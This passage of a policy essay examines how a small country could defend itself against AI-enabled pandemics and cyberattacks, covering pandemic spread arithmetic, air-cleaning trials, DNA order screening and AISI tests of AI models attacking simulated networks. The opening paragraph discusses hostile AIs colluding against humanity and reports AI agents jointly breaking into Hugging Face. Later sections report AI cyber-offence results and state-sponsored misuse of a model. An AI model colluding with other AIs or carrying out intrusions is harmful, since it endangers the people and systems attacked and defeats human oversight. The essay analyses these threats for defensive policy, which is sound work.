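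Finnveden worried that several hostile AIs, even ones with separate histories, might join forces against humanity and share what they gained. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't instead make a deal with people and inform on the rest, since people have courts and laws that make their promises easier to believe. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which accusations were true once the AIs were much cleverer than people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did work together, but they all ran on one company's models, so the episode is weak evidence of how rivals' systems would behave.

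Demski's objection applies much less to defences that people already understand. An engineer can test an air filter or a hand-operated valve without asking an AI whether it works. A government that fears sabotage of this kind could buy simple equipment now and be more wary of designs that none of its own experts can check.

### Preparing for an attack that gets through

In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, proposes mostly simple measures. After a hurricane, American emergency services send help from regions the storm missed. An AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once, so each community would have to look after itself for a time. Franco recommends local stocks of food, fuel, water and medicine, first-aid training for volunteers, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties while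 their computers are failing. Households would keep cash and have solar panels, batteries or generators.

For essential services, he borrows an American military rule that every important system needs three backups, the last for emergencies only. Some of the backups should work without the internet or any information technology. He thinks the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted oil supplies to the East Coast, may have been worse because the company had not properly prepared to shut the pipeline down and restart it by hand.

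These measures would help against several dangers, even if deterrence had failed. But Franco's piece is opinion, and it gives no cost estimates or evidence of how many lives such a programme would save. The two places he uses as models, Sweden and Taiwan, are both rich. His point about regions is also discouraging for small countries, because a disaster that covers a corner of the United States could cover all of Tavaria. Tavaria would then need help from abroad when its neighbours might have none to spare.

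### Small countries and foreign suppliers

Some of these measures cost too much for poor countries. If a battery, a solar panel and a store of food cost $1,000 per household, that is just over 1 per cent of a year's income for a household earning $80,000, but half a year's income for one earning $2,000. Training volunteers and rehearsing manual procedures mostly takes people's time, which costs less where wages are low.

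Some countries may be unable to get advanced defences even if they can afford them. In October 2026 Buterin warned that people could become second-, third- or fourth-class citizens in their access to AI models, depending on their credentials and nationality. Payment problems, identity checks and regional restrictions already limit access in countries such as Argentina, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* ("Vitalik Buterin warns that ultra-regulated AI could deepen inequality"). Buterin would rather restrict what a model can do than who may use it. He praised Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, for leaving advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. But defenders also have to find weaknesses before they can fix them, so a model without these skills may be less useful to countries that can't get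 anything better.

A country using open-weight models would not depend on a foreign company's permission. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, the parameters would fit in the memory of about 18 H100 chips, which would have cost about $560,000 in 2025. A small government could afford that, though it would need more chips to serve many users at once. But a country outside the MIRI agreement might be unable to buy the chips, which would limit its ability to run defensive systems as well as dangerous ones. If it rented chips in member countries instead, their owners could cut it off during a crisis.

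Buterin would reduce such dependence by making more things locally. In *d/acc*, he imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. Until then, a vaccine factory in a small country is likely to need imported equipment and ingredients, and exporting countries may keep both during a worldwide outbreak. A government with little money would do best to begin with things that keep working after deliveries stop, such as a stock of medicine, a well with a hand pump and a waterworks that its staff can run without computers.

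## Whether a country can keep out an engineered pandemic

Medicine and hand pumps help people live through a pandemic, but a country is better off if the disease can't spread there. Whether it can spread depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. R depends on the pathogen, but also on how clean indoor air is, how soon people learn they are infected, and how many are immune. A government can change the last three without another country's consent.

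### What one imported case does

Imagine that an infected traveller arrives in a country where R is 0.5. On average, two such travellers infect one person between them, and it takes two people infected in that way to infect one more. Adding up all the generations gives the expected number of cases per import, including the traveller:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

| R at home | Cases per import | Cases from 1,000 imports |
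|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50,000 |

When R is below 1, carelessness abroad can make more people fall ill, but every chain of infection still dies out. If it raises the number of imported cases from 10 to 1,000, for example, a hundred times as many people fall ill.

When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and one import can start an epidemic, though it won't if the first few people happen to infect nobody. In a simple standard model where people stay infectious for random lengths of time, the chance that one import starts an epidemic is 1 − 1/R. If R is 1.5, the chance is one in three for one import and 98 per cent for ten. A border closure that stopped 90 of 100 infected travellers would therefore hardly reduce the chance of an epidemic.

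Starting with a tenth as many cases would still delay the epidemic, by a little over three weeks if cases double every week. Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues (2023), in *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission*, cite a review of influenza research that similarly concluded that restricting at least 90 per cent of air travel would probably delay a pandemic by three to four weeks.

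### Whether an eighteenfold cut is enough

Buterin's case for defence at home depends largely on pushing R below 1. In *My response to AI 2027*, he guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people immediately to quarantine could cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to an eighteenfold cut. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 times, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

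Textbooks usually put the R of measles at 12 to 18 in a population where nobody is immune. The table shows the R that remains after cuts of different sizes.

| Cut in transmission | R if measles starts at 12 | R if measles starts at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18 times | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20 times | 0.6 | 0.9 |

His claim about measles holds near the top of his range but not at the bottom. An eighteenfold cut in transmission is enough to shrink an outbreak if each case would otherwise infect 12 people, but if each would infect 18, the cut only brings that number down to one, the threshold for sustained spread.

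The textbook range may also be too narrow. In *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of measles transmission to 172 surveys of antibodies in people's blood, from 57 countries. Three-quarters of the estimates were below 12, but 12 per cent were above 18, and the highest was 147. That figure is very uncertain and comes from a survey from before vaccination began, so no government should plan around it. Some of the variation reflects differences in how researchers ran the surveys. But estimates tended to be slightly higher where households were larger, so a defence that works in one country might fail in another against the same disease.

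Multiplying the three factors assumes that each measure works just as well on the infections the others don't prevent. If most of the remaining infections happen at home, for example, office filters won't cut them fourfold.

No country would manage to cover everyone, either. Take a pathogen with an R of 6, and let u be the share of infected people whom the defences don't reach. If those people spread the disease at the full rate and everyone else spreads it at an eighteenth of that rate, then

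R at home = 6 × [(1 − u)/18 + u].

With full coverage, R is 0.33, and each imported case leads to 1.5 cases. If the defences miss a tenth of spreaders, R is 0.9 and each imported case leads to 10 cases. If they miss a fifth, R is about 1.5 and the disease spreads. The defences can miss just under 12 per cent of spreaders before R reaches 1, or about 3 per cent for a disease that starts with an R of 12.

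The formula optimistically assumes that people outside the defences are no more likely than others to catch the disease, and that everyone mixes at random. If people outside the defences mostly meet one another, R among them stays close to 6, so an epidemic can start even if there are few of them. Singapore had this problem in 2020, when it kept Covid-19 low in most of the city but could barely control it in the dormitories where foreign workers lived.

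### Cleaner air in practice

Better air is the largest of Buterin's three factors, but trials in real buildings have found much smaller effects. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* describes a seven-week study of 38 students in two Swiss classes that used portable air filters for part of the time. The filters reduced airborne particles by 77 per cent, a factor of just over four, but the estimated risk of infection fell by only 27 per cent, a factor of about 1.4. With so few students, the true effect could have been anything from a 56 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise.

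Care homes have provided larger tests. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned English homes to receive filters in communal rooms and bedrooms or to carry on as usual. The researchers counted infections among 1,158 residents of the 91 homes that completed the trial. Residents with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, and the others averaged 1.04. After adjusting for differences between the homes, the researchers estimated that filters reduced infections by 8 per cent, with a margin of error from a 36 per cent reduction to a 33 per cent increase. Even the largest reduction in that range is well short of a fourfold cut, which would be 75 per cent.

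Two trials in aged care had similar results:

- Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, fitted lamps that kill airborne microbes in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian homes. They compared six-week periods with the lamps on and off over 110 weeks. Infections were 9 per cent lower with the lamps on, which could have been chance. A further analysis, which the researchers added after the trial grew longer than planned, found a statistically significant 12 per cent reduction.
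- *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* reports a trial with purifiers in the rooms of 135 residents. With purifiers, 25 per cent caught an infection, against 34 per cent without them, and again this could have been chance.

These trials don't rule out a fourfold cut. Residents could still catch an infection from a nurse at close range or in an untreated room, and the English bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting. If a whole country cleaned its air, fewer visitors would bring infections into the homes. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a French nursing-home trial that may reduce the uncertainty.

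Until somebody demonstrates a larger effect, though, a cautious government would assume a smaller one. With the Swiss estimate for air and Buterin's guesses for the other two factors, the measures would reduce a pathogen's R from 6 to 0.97, and each imported case would lead to nearly 40 cases. With the English estimate, R would fall only to 1.2 and the disease would spread. The same measures would still stop a pathogen with an R of 3, roughly that of the original Covid-19 virus.

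### Borders during Covid-19

A country that can't always keep R below 1 can try to keep imported infections close to zero. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared age-adjusted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict, in 193 countries and territories in 2020 and 2021. The governments of Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan had an explicit policy of keeping the virus out and stamping out any outbreak. On average, these five had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the rest had 166.5 more. Islands averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 and other places 194.3.

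Closing the border did not produce these results by itself. About 83 per cent of the governments banned arrivals from every region at some point, and mainland governments did so about as often as island ones. Longer closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere, and the link weakened when Boyd and his colleagues adjusted for government corruption. A briefing on the study from PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, lists six islands and Mongolia as having had fewer deaths than expected. All seven quarantined arrivals.

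Studies of border closures alone are less encouraging. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* compared similar countries with and without closures. It found no evidence that closures slowed the virus, but did find a strong link between domestic lockdowns and slower spread. Poirier and colleagues examined the first 22 weeks of the pandemic in 166 countries. Of the 103 total closures they could analyse, transmission fell after 41, rose after 28 and showed no clear change after 34. Closing late, after 21 March 2020, was the factor most consistently linked to a bad result.

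Timing explains most of this apparent conflict. Once a virus is spreading at home, a few more infected travellers make little difference, so closing the border late achieves little. The governments that succeeded had to both close their borders early and push R below 1 whenever the virus escaped from quarantine, as it did several times in Australia and New Zealand.

Closing a border mainly delays a pandemic. New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, according to *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024). Its excess deaths came in 2022 and 2023, after most people had been able to get a vaccine, and closely matched its confirmed Covid-19 deaths. Over all four years, the estimate was about 1,040 more deaths than expected, with a range from 1,134 fewer to 2,927 more. The delay would have saved far fewer people if there had been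 no vaccine.

Countries that kept the virus out did not always have heavier restrictions. *A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes* (Summers, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) compared rich island countries and found that New Zealand typically had the lightest restrictions and Australia the heaviest.

None of these studies is an experiment, and the countries that kept the virus out had other advantages, such as being islands or having capable governments. China is the main exception to the geographical rule, but it relied on mass testing and widespread digital surveillance, and it gave up the policy in December 2022 after the much more contagious Omicron variant arrived. Someone designing a pathogen might try to make it at least as contagious as Omicron.

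### Silent spread and simultaneous releases

Governments could close their borders in early 2020 because they knew a new virus existed. If a pathogen caused no symptoms for months, infected travellers would arrive looking healthy, and nobody would have a reason to stop them. If infections doubled every week, ten would become more than ten million in twenty weeks. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, although HIV spread much more slowly than this because it isn't airborne.

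Silent spread would also remove much of the defence inside the country, because people can't quarantine for an infection that no test detects. Buterin's threefold cut from quarantine would disappear. The other two factors would still cut transmission sixfold, which would bring a pathogen with an R of 6 down to 1, the threshold for sustained spread. With the Swiss estimate for air instead of Buterin's, R would be 2.9.

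Buterin would rely here on his sensors to detect unfamiliar viruses. The usual laboratory method, PCR, copies a stretch of genetic material that the tester has chosen in advance, so it finds only what the tester already knows to look for. The sensors would read whatever viral genes were present, and he argues that they would also detect pathogens that were harmful only in combination.

Careful neighbours help a great deal with one part of biological defence, early warning. If one country finds the pathogen and announces it, every other country can act, which makes detection close to a best-shot good. But this works only if the pathogen reaches a country that is looking for it and that country's government tells the others. A government that can't count on this could still monitor its own sewage and the waste from arriving aircraft.

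Border controls don't help if attackers release a pathogen in many places inside the country at once. Suppose they infect 10,000 people directly. With an R of 0.33, there would be about 15,000 cases in all, a limited disaster. With an R of 0.9, there would be about 100,000. R might not stay at 0.9, because it depends on finding and isolating infected people quickly, and laboratories and health workers can handle only so many at a time. If that work broke down, R could rise above 1 and the outbreak could sustain itself.

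### Mirror life

The defences described so far interrupt the spread of disease between people, but a mirror bacterium might not need people to spread it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would use the opposite set. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists said they thought this was at least a decade away and called on researchers not to try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

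They feared that human and animal immune systems would largely fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other natural enemies that limit ordinary bacteria could not attack it. It might then multiply in soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. An important uncertainty is how well it would grow in nature, since it couldn't digest much of what ordinary bacteria eat.

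If the scientists are right, R among people would no longer determine whether a country could keep the infection out. Somebody could catch it from a garden in a country that had admitted no infected traveller, because wind, rivers and birds could carry the organism in even if the airports were closed. Buterin admits that his measures would not stop mirror life. He finds it easier to see how people could defend themselves against it on equal terms, but he doesn't explain how. Unless somebody finds a defence that works outdoors, every country's safety would depend on no laboratory anywhere making the organism, which is a pure weakest-link case.

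### What AI adds

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) reported that almost all the AI leaders its journalists had asked in private named the same worst fear, a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. Axios called this plausible but not likely. AI could make it harder for a country to protect itself by letting more people abroad make a pathogen, which would increase the number of imports, or by helping skilled people make a more contagious one, which would raise R.

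The best direct evidence concerns unskilled people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

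Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

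The result is reassuring about novices using the AI of mid-2025, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them are both improving. They also suggest that experts may gain more than novices, since an expert can tell when the AI is wrong. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that work on AI and biological risk has focused too much on novices. He thinks AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biology.

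Developers had been cautious about some of the same models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5, which became available to participants late in the trial. Both companies based their decisions largely on tests of knowledge and planning, and Hong and colleagues found that good results on such tests may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. But a developer has to decide before anyone can run an eight-week trial, and underestimating the risk could do far more harm than overestimating it.

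### Screening orders for DNA

The participants in the trial did not have to obtain their own materials. Outside a trial, many people who wanted to build a virus would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the company that makes it can refuse to sell. Screening means comparing each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. This can stop an attack before the virus is built, whether the buyer's plans came from a textbook or an AI.

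How widely gene synthesis orders are screened depends more on companies than on countries. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen their orders. They include American, European and Chinese firms, and the group says they have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. Governments have mostly relied on voluntary guidance, which the United States issued in 2010 and Britain in 2024. The American government also told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to rewrite those rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory.

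Screening 80 per cent of the supply would stop fewer than 80 per cent of attackers if some deliberately bought from companies that don't screen. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, and the companies that screen catch every one who orders from them. If all 100 chose a supplier at random, 20 would get their order. If half of them knew which companies don't screen, those 50 would succeed, as would 10 of the others, for a total of 60. Raising coverage to 95 per cent would reduce that total only to between 52 and 53.

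Screening is also imperfect. In a test that scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that good screening should have stopped. The problem is as much a lack of competence as an unwillingness to screen, and better software and regular testing could correct much of it. Screening is harder to apply to machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, because there may be no outside company to check the order.

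A government that wants wider screening can influence suppliers abroad by forbidding its own universities, hospitals and companies to buy from anyone who doesn't screen. If enough large markets did this, a supplier that refused to screen would lose more in sales than it saved on checks. The pressure would be weakest on suppliers that sold mainly in their own country, where that country's government would still decide whether to require screening.

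## Whether a country can secure its networks alone

A government can quarantine travellers, but its hospitals and power stations already run on software written in other countries. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, customers everywhere can install the fix, so finding and fixing flaws is close to a best-shot good. But until somebody fixes a flaw, it exposes all those customers at once, and a supplier with poor security can be the weakest link, passing an attack on to everyone who buys from it.

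### From a Ukrainian accounting program to Danish ports

In June 2017, attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and hid destructive software in the program's updates. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as Russian military hackers. The software, known as NotPetya, disabled computers across Ukraine and then spread through the internal networks of foreign companies that did business there. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, lost the use of port terminals in several countries.

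More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a fix for a Windows flaw that the malware exploited. This was the best-shot part of the defence, since one company's work could protect computers all over the world. But many organisations had not installed the fix. NotPetya could also take passwords from an infected computer and use them to log in to others on the same network, including some that had the fix. A mostly careful company could therefore lose its computers because of one supplier's infected updates and a few neglected machines in a foreign office.

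Denmark's government had no authority over the Ukrainian supplier. But Maersk could have limited the damage by separating its Ukrainian office's network from the networks that ran its ports. That separation would have resembled the wall that Brooks's distrustful islander builds down the middle of the island.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Attackers have since begun to use AI for much of this work. On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack and shut down several applications. It had restored most of them by 19 November, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a freely available program in which a language model carries out most of an attack by itself. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting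 AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using the same program.

In late November, Canada discovered a breach of the website where companies apply for permits to export military goods. The breach affected 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*. The Canadian government has not named the attackers or linked the breach to the one in Europe. It said that many of the flaws such attackers exploit are well known, and that AI helps them find and use those flaws faster.

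When a flaw is well known, somebody has usually published a fix, and a government's safety depends on how soon it installs it. In October, Canada took some websites offline to fix two flaws in PHP, a programming language that websites around the world use. It didn't need another government's cooperation to do this, but it did need the people who maintain PHP to write the fix. (Nobody has said that the attackers got into the export system through PHP.)

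One country's improvements may also shift attacks to others. Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, warned companies in April that "attackers go where defences are weakest", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. A program like ARTEX can try many targets with little effort, so its users have little reason to persist with a difficult one unless they want something only that target has.

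### What AI systems can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. It uses short exercises, in which the model must find a weakness and retrieve hidden text, and simulated networks, in which it must combine many steps into a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts.

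The table gives results from three simulated networks.

| Simulated network | Results |
|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks a human expert would need 20 hours to take over in 32 steps | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer version finished 6 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Mythos Preview failed in April. The newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts in May |
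| Zero Energy: a company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to results published in December. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed |

The first two networks were easy targets because the models began with access, no one was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

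AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do, based on how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then outperformed both trends. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete almost all of those, so the test can no longer measure how much further they could go.

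AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models carried out original security research and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

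Even so, the test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's stronger protections. The network had automated defences but no security staff, and a configuration error let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Many real networks have weaker protections than Zero Energy.

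Results on real software are more mixed. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than three-fifths of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but whose release led to no catastrophe. But OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible, so the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about models that nobody can supervise.

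### Who gets the strongest models first

A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, so developers have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organisations. AISI could also test it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. OpenAI also began expanding a similar programme in April. The 16 participants listed in VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* are all headquartered in the United States.

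Other governments asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model and had trouble getting it. French ministers demanded it for European banks and companies, and in May the European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to argue for it. Anthropic reportedly wanted to give several dozen more organisations access, but the White House refused, citing security concerns (TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*).

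In June the US government ordered Anthropic not to supply certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. Anthropic's programme had about 200 members by then, and some, such as the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access to Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join, but after the order Anthropic told it that access was no longer possible, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

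The White House's concern was reasonable, because every additional organisation with the model is another place where somebody could steal or misuse it. But the restrictions harmed excluded countries more than they harmed America.

Tavaria, the small country with four AI inspectors, has no AI developer of its own. Suppose its tax office uses Windows computers, a website written in PHP and a payment program that a local firm wrote 15 years ago. Microsoft can use the newest models to find and fix flaws in Windows, and other companies may do the same for PHP. Tavaria will receive those fixes even if nobody in its government has used the models. But nobody abroad has much reason to look for flaws in the payment program and fix them. Tavaria could ask an American company to do it, but that company would then know how to break into the tax office and would answer to another government.

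A government that finds a software flaw may also prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying or attack. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin describes a common view that countries need to stockpile flaws to deter attackers. If the best-equipped defender does this, its discoveries protect nobody else. Small Wars Journal reports that in June 2026 the US president put the Treasury Department in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to fix first. Other countries would benefit from the clearinghouse to the extent that its findings led to published fixes.

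Britain shows that a country can get access to advanced AI without having a leading AI company. By October, two British trials had used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, and AISI was again receiving major American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In return, American companies benefit from AISI's expertise, which a small country would find hard to match. Yet the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still worried that other countries were developing much of the technology on which Britain's public services and national security would depend, and ENISA's experience suggests that his worry was justified.

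### How long defenders have to make repairs

The head start lasts until attackers can use a comparable model without supervision. In September 2025 Anthropic determined that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into technology companies, banks and government agencies. A developer can detect such activity when the model runs on the developer's computers, but not when people download an open-weight model and run it themselves. So far, though, most documented criminal use has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

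AISI compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with closed models released earlier. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as good at short exercises as the best closed models from February. On the simulated networks, it was closer to a model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short exercises and did worse on the networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

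The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer than the results suggest. But it had no evidence yet that open-weight models would match the unusually large improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly as they had matched earlier improvements. Small Wars Journal credits GLM-5.2 with "Mythos-like capabilities", but in AISI's tests it performed like older, weaker models. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

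Once the models are available, using them costs little. AISI estimates that a long attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Defenders get 4 to 7 months only if they have the closed model from the beginning. An agency without access gets the open-weight model on the same day as the attackers, so it has no head start in searching its own software. Tavaria's payment program would be in this position. A ban on open-weight models would not solve Tavaria's problem, because it would also take away the best flaw-finding tool Tavaria could get without another country's permission.

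Even defenders with early access need time to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. The NCSC tells organisations to fix flaws within hours, but hospitals and water companies may need longer because they may have to test the fix on specialised equipment and wait until they can safely switch that equipment off. When NotPetya struck, many organisations had left the Windows flaw it exploited unfixed for more than three months. A delay that long would use up most of a four-month head start.

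The table shows how much depends on how quickly organisations install a fix. It assumes that the fix is available on the first day and that organisations install it on half of the remaining machines in each period. The periods are invented.

| Time to fix half of the remaining machines | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Almost none | Almost none |
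| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

If finding the flaw and writing the fix took two months, and organisations then patched half of their remaining exposed machines each month, a quarter of the machines would still be exposed at the end of the fourth month. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Organisations that install the fix late may therefore be in more danger than they were before it was published.

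A few exposed machines need not cause a national catastrophe. If a country has 1,000 separate waterworks and 1 per cent remain exposed, an attacker might disable ten of them. That would be serious for the people they serve, but the other 990 would keep working. But if all 1,000 depend on the same control company, one exposed machine there could let an attacker disable them all. A government can reduce this danger at home by keeping essential services from sharing a single point of failure, even when it can't secure them all.

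### Whether defenders will eventually have the advantage

Buterin predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders. As evidence, he cites a long decline in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, although he took the trend from a survey that an AI system compiled. He also cites progress in sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does less damage elsewhere.

Buterin expects some flaws to survive because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a program to do, and because developers will often choose to add features to an unimportant program rather than make it safer. He thinks neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive, but the first may. For example, a hospital might want any doctor to be able to open a patient's records in an emergency, but not a thief with a doctor's password. Even software without bugs could let the thief in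 if it only checks the password.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts. He also concedes that if attackers alone had a superintelligent system for finding bugs, they would find many at first.

Varian modelled a contest of this kind, in which the result depends on the difference between the attacker's and the defender's efforts. Each side compares the cost of effort with the potential gain. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter attacks. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacks continue anyway.

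Suppose each side has 100 at stake, and a unit of effort costs the defender 2 and the attacker 5. At those costs, the attacker gives up. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 1, the defender has to make the maximum effort. If AI later cuts the defender's cost to 0.5, the attacker gives up again. Buterin may be right about the last stage, but a country that gets good defensive tools late would spend longer in the middle stage. A hostile state might also value success far more than a criminal does, in which case the defender's cost would have to fall further to deter it.

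The Zero Energy test fits Buterin's argument better than it first appears, because an organisation with the same model could run it against a copy of its own network for about $168, then close any route it found. It could repeat the test whenever a better model came out. But the repairs would cost more than the test, because people have to make them without stopping the services that depend on the network.

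Old equipment will probably keep defenders at a disadvantage for the longest. If a water company replaces its control equipment evenly over 20 years, three-quarters of the old equipment will still be in use after five. Its manufacturer may have closed or stopped writing fixes. The NCSC advises organisations to replace internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, or take them offline. Until then, it advises them to assume that attackers may already be inside. A government can order its waterworks to disconnect such systems without asking anyone abroad. But staff would then have to visit the pumps to adjust them, and a payment network can't work offline.

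## Whether well-controlled AI can contain an out-of-control one abroad

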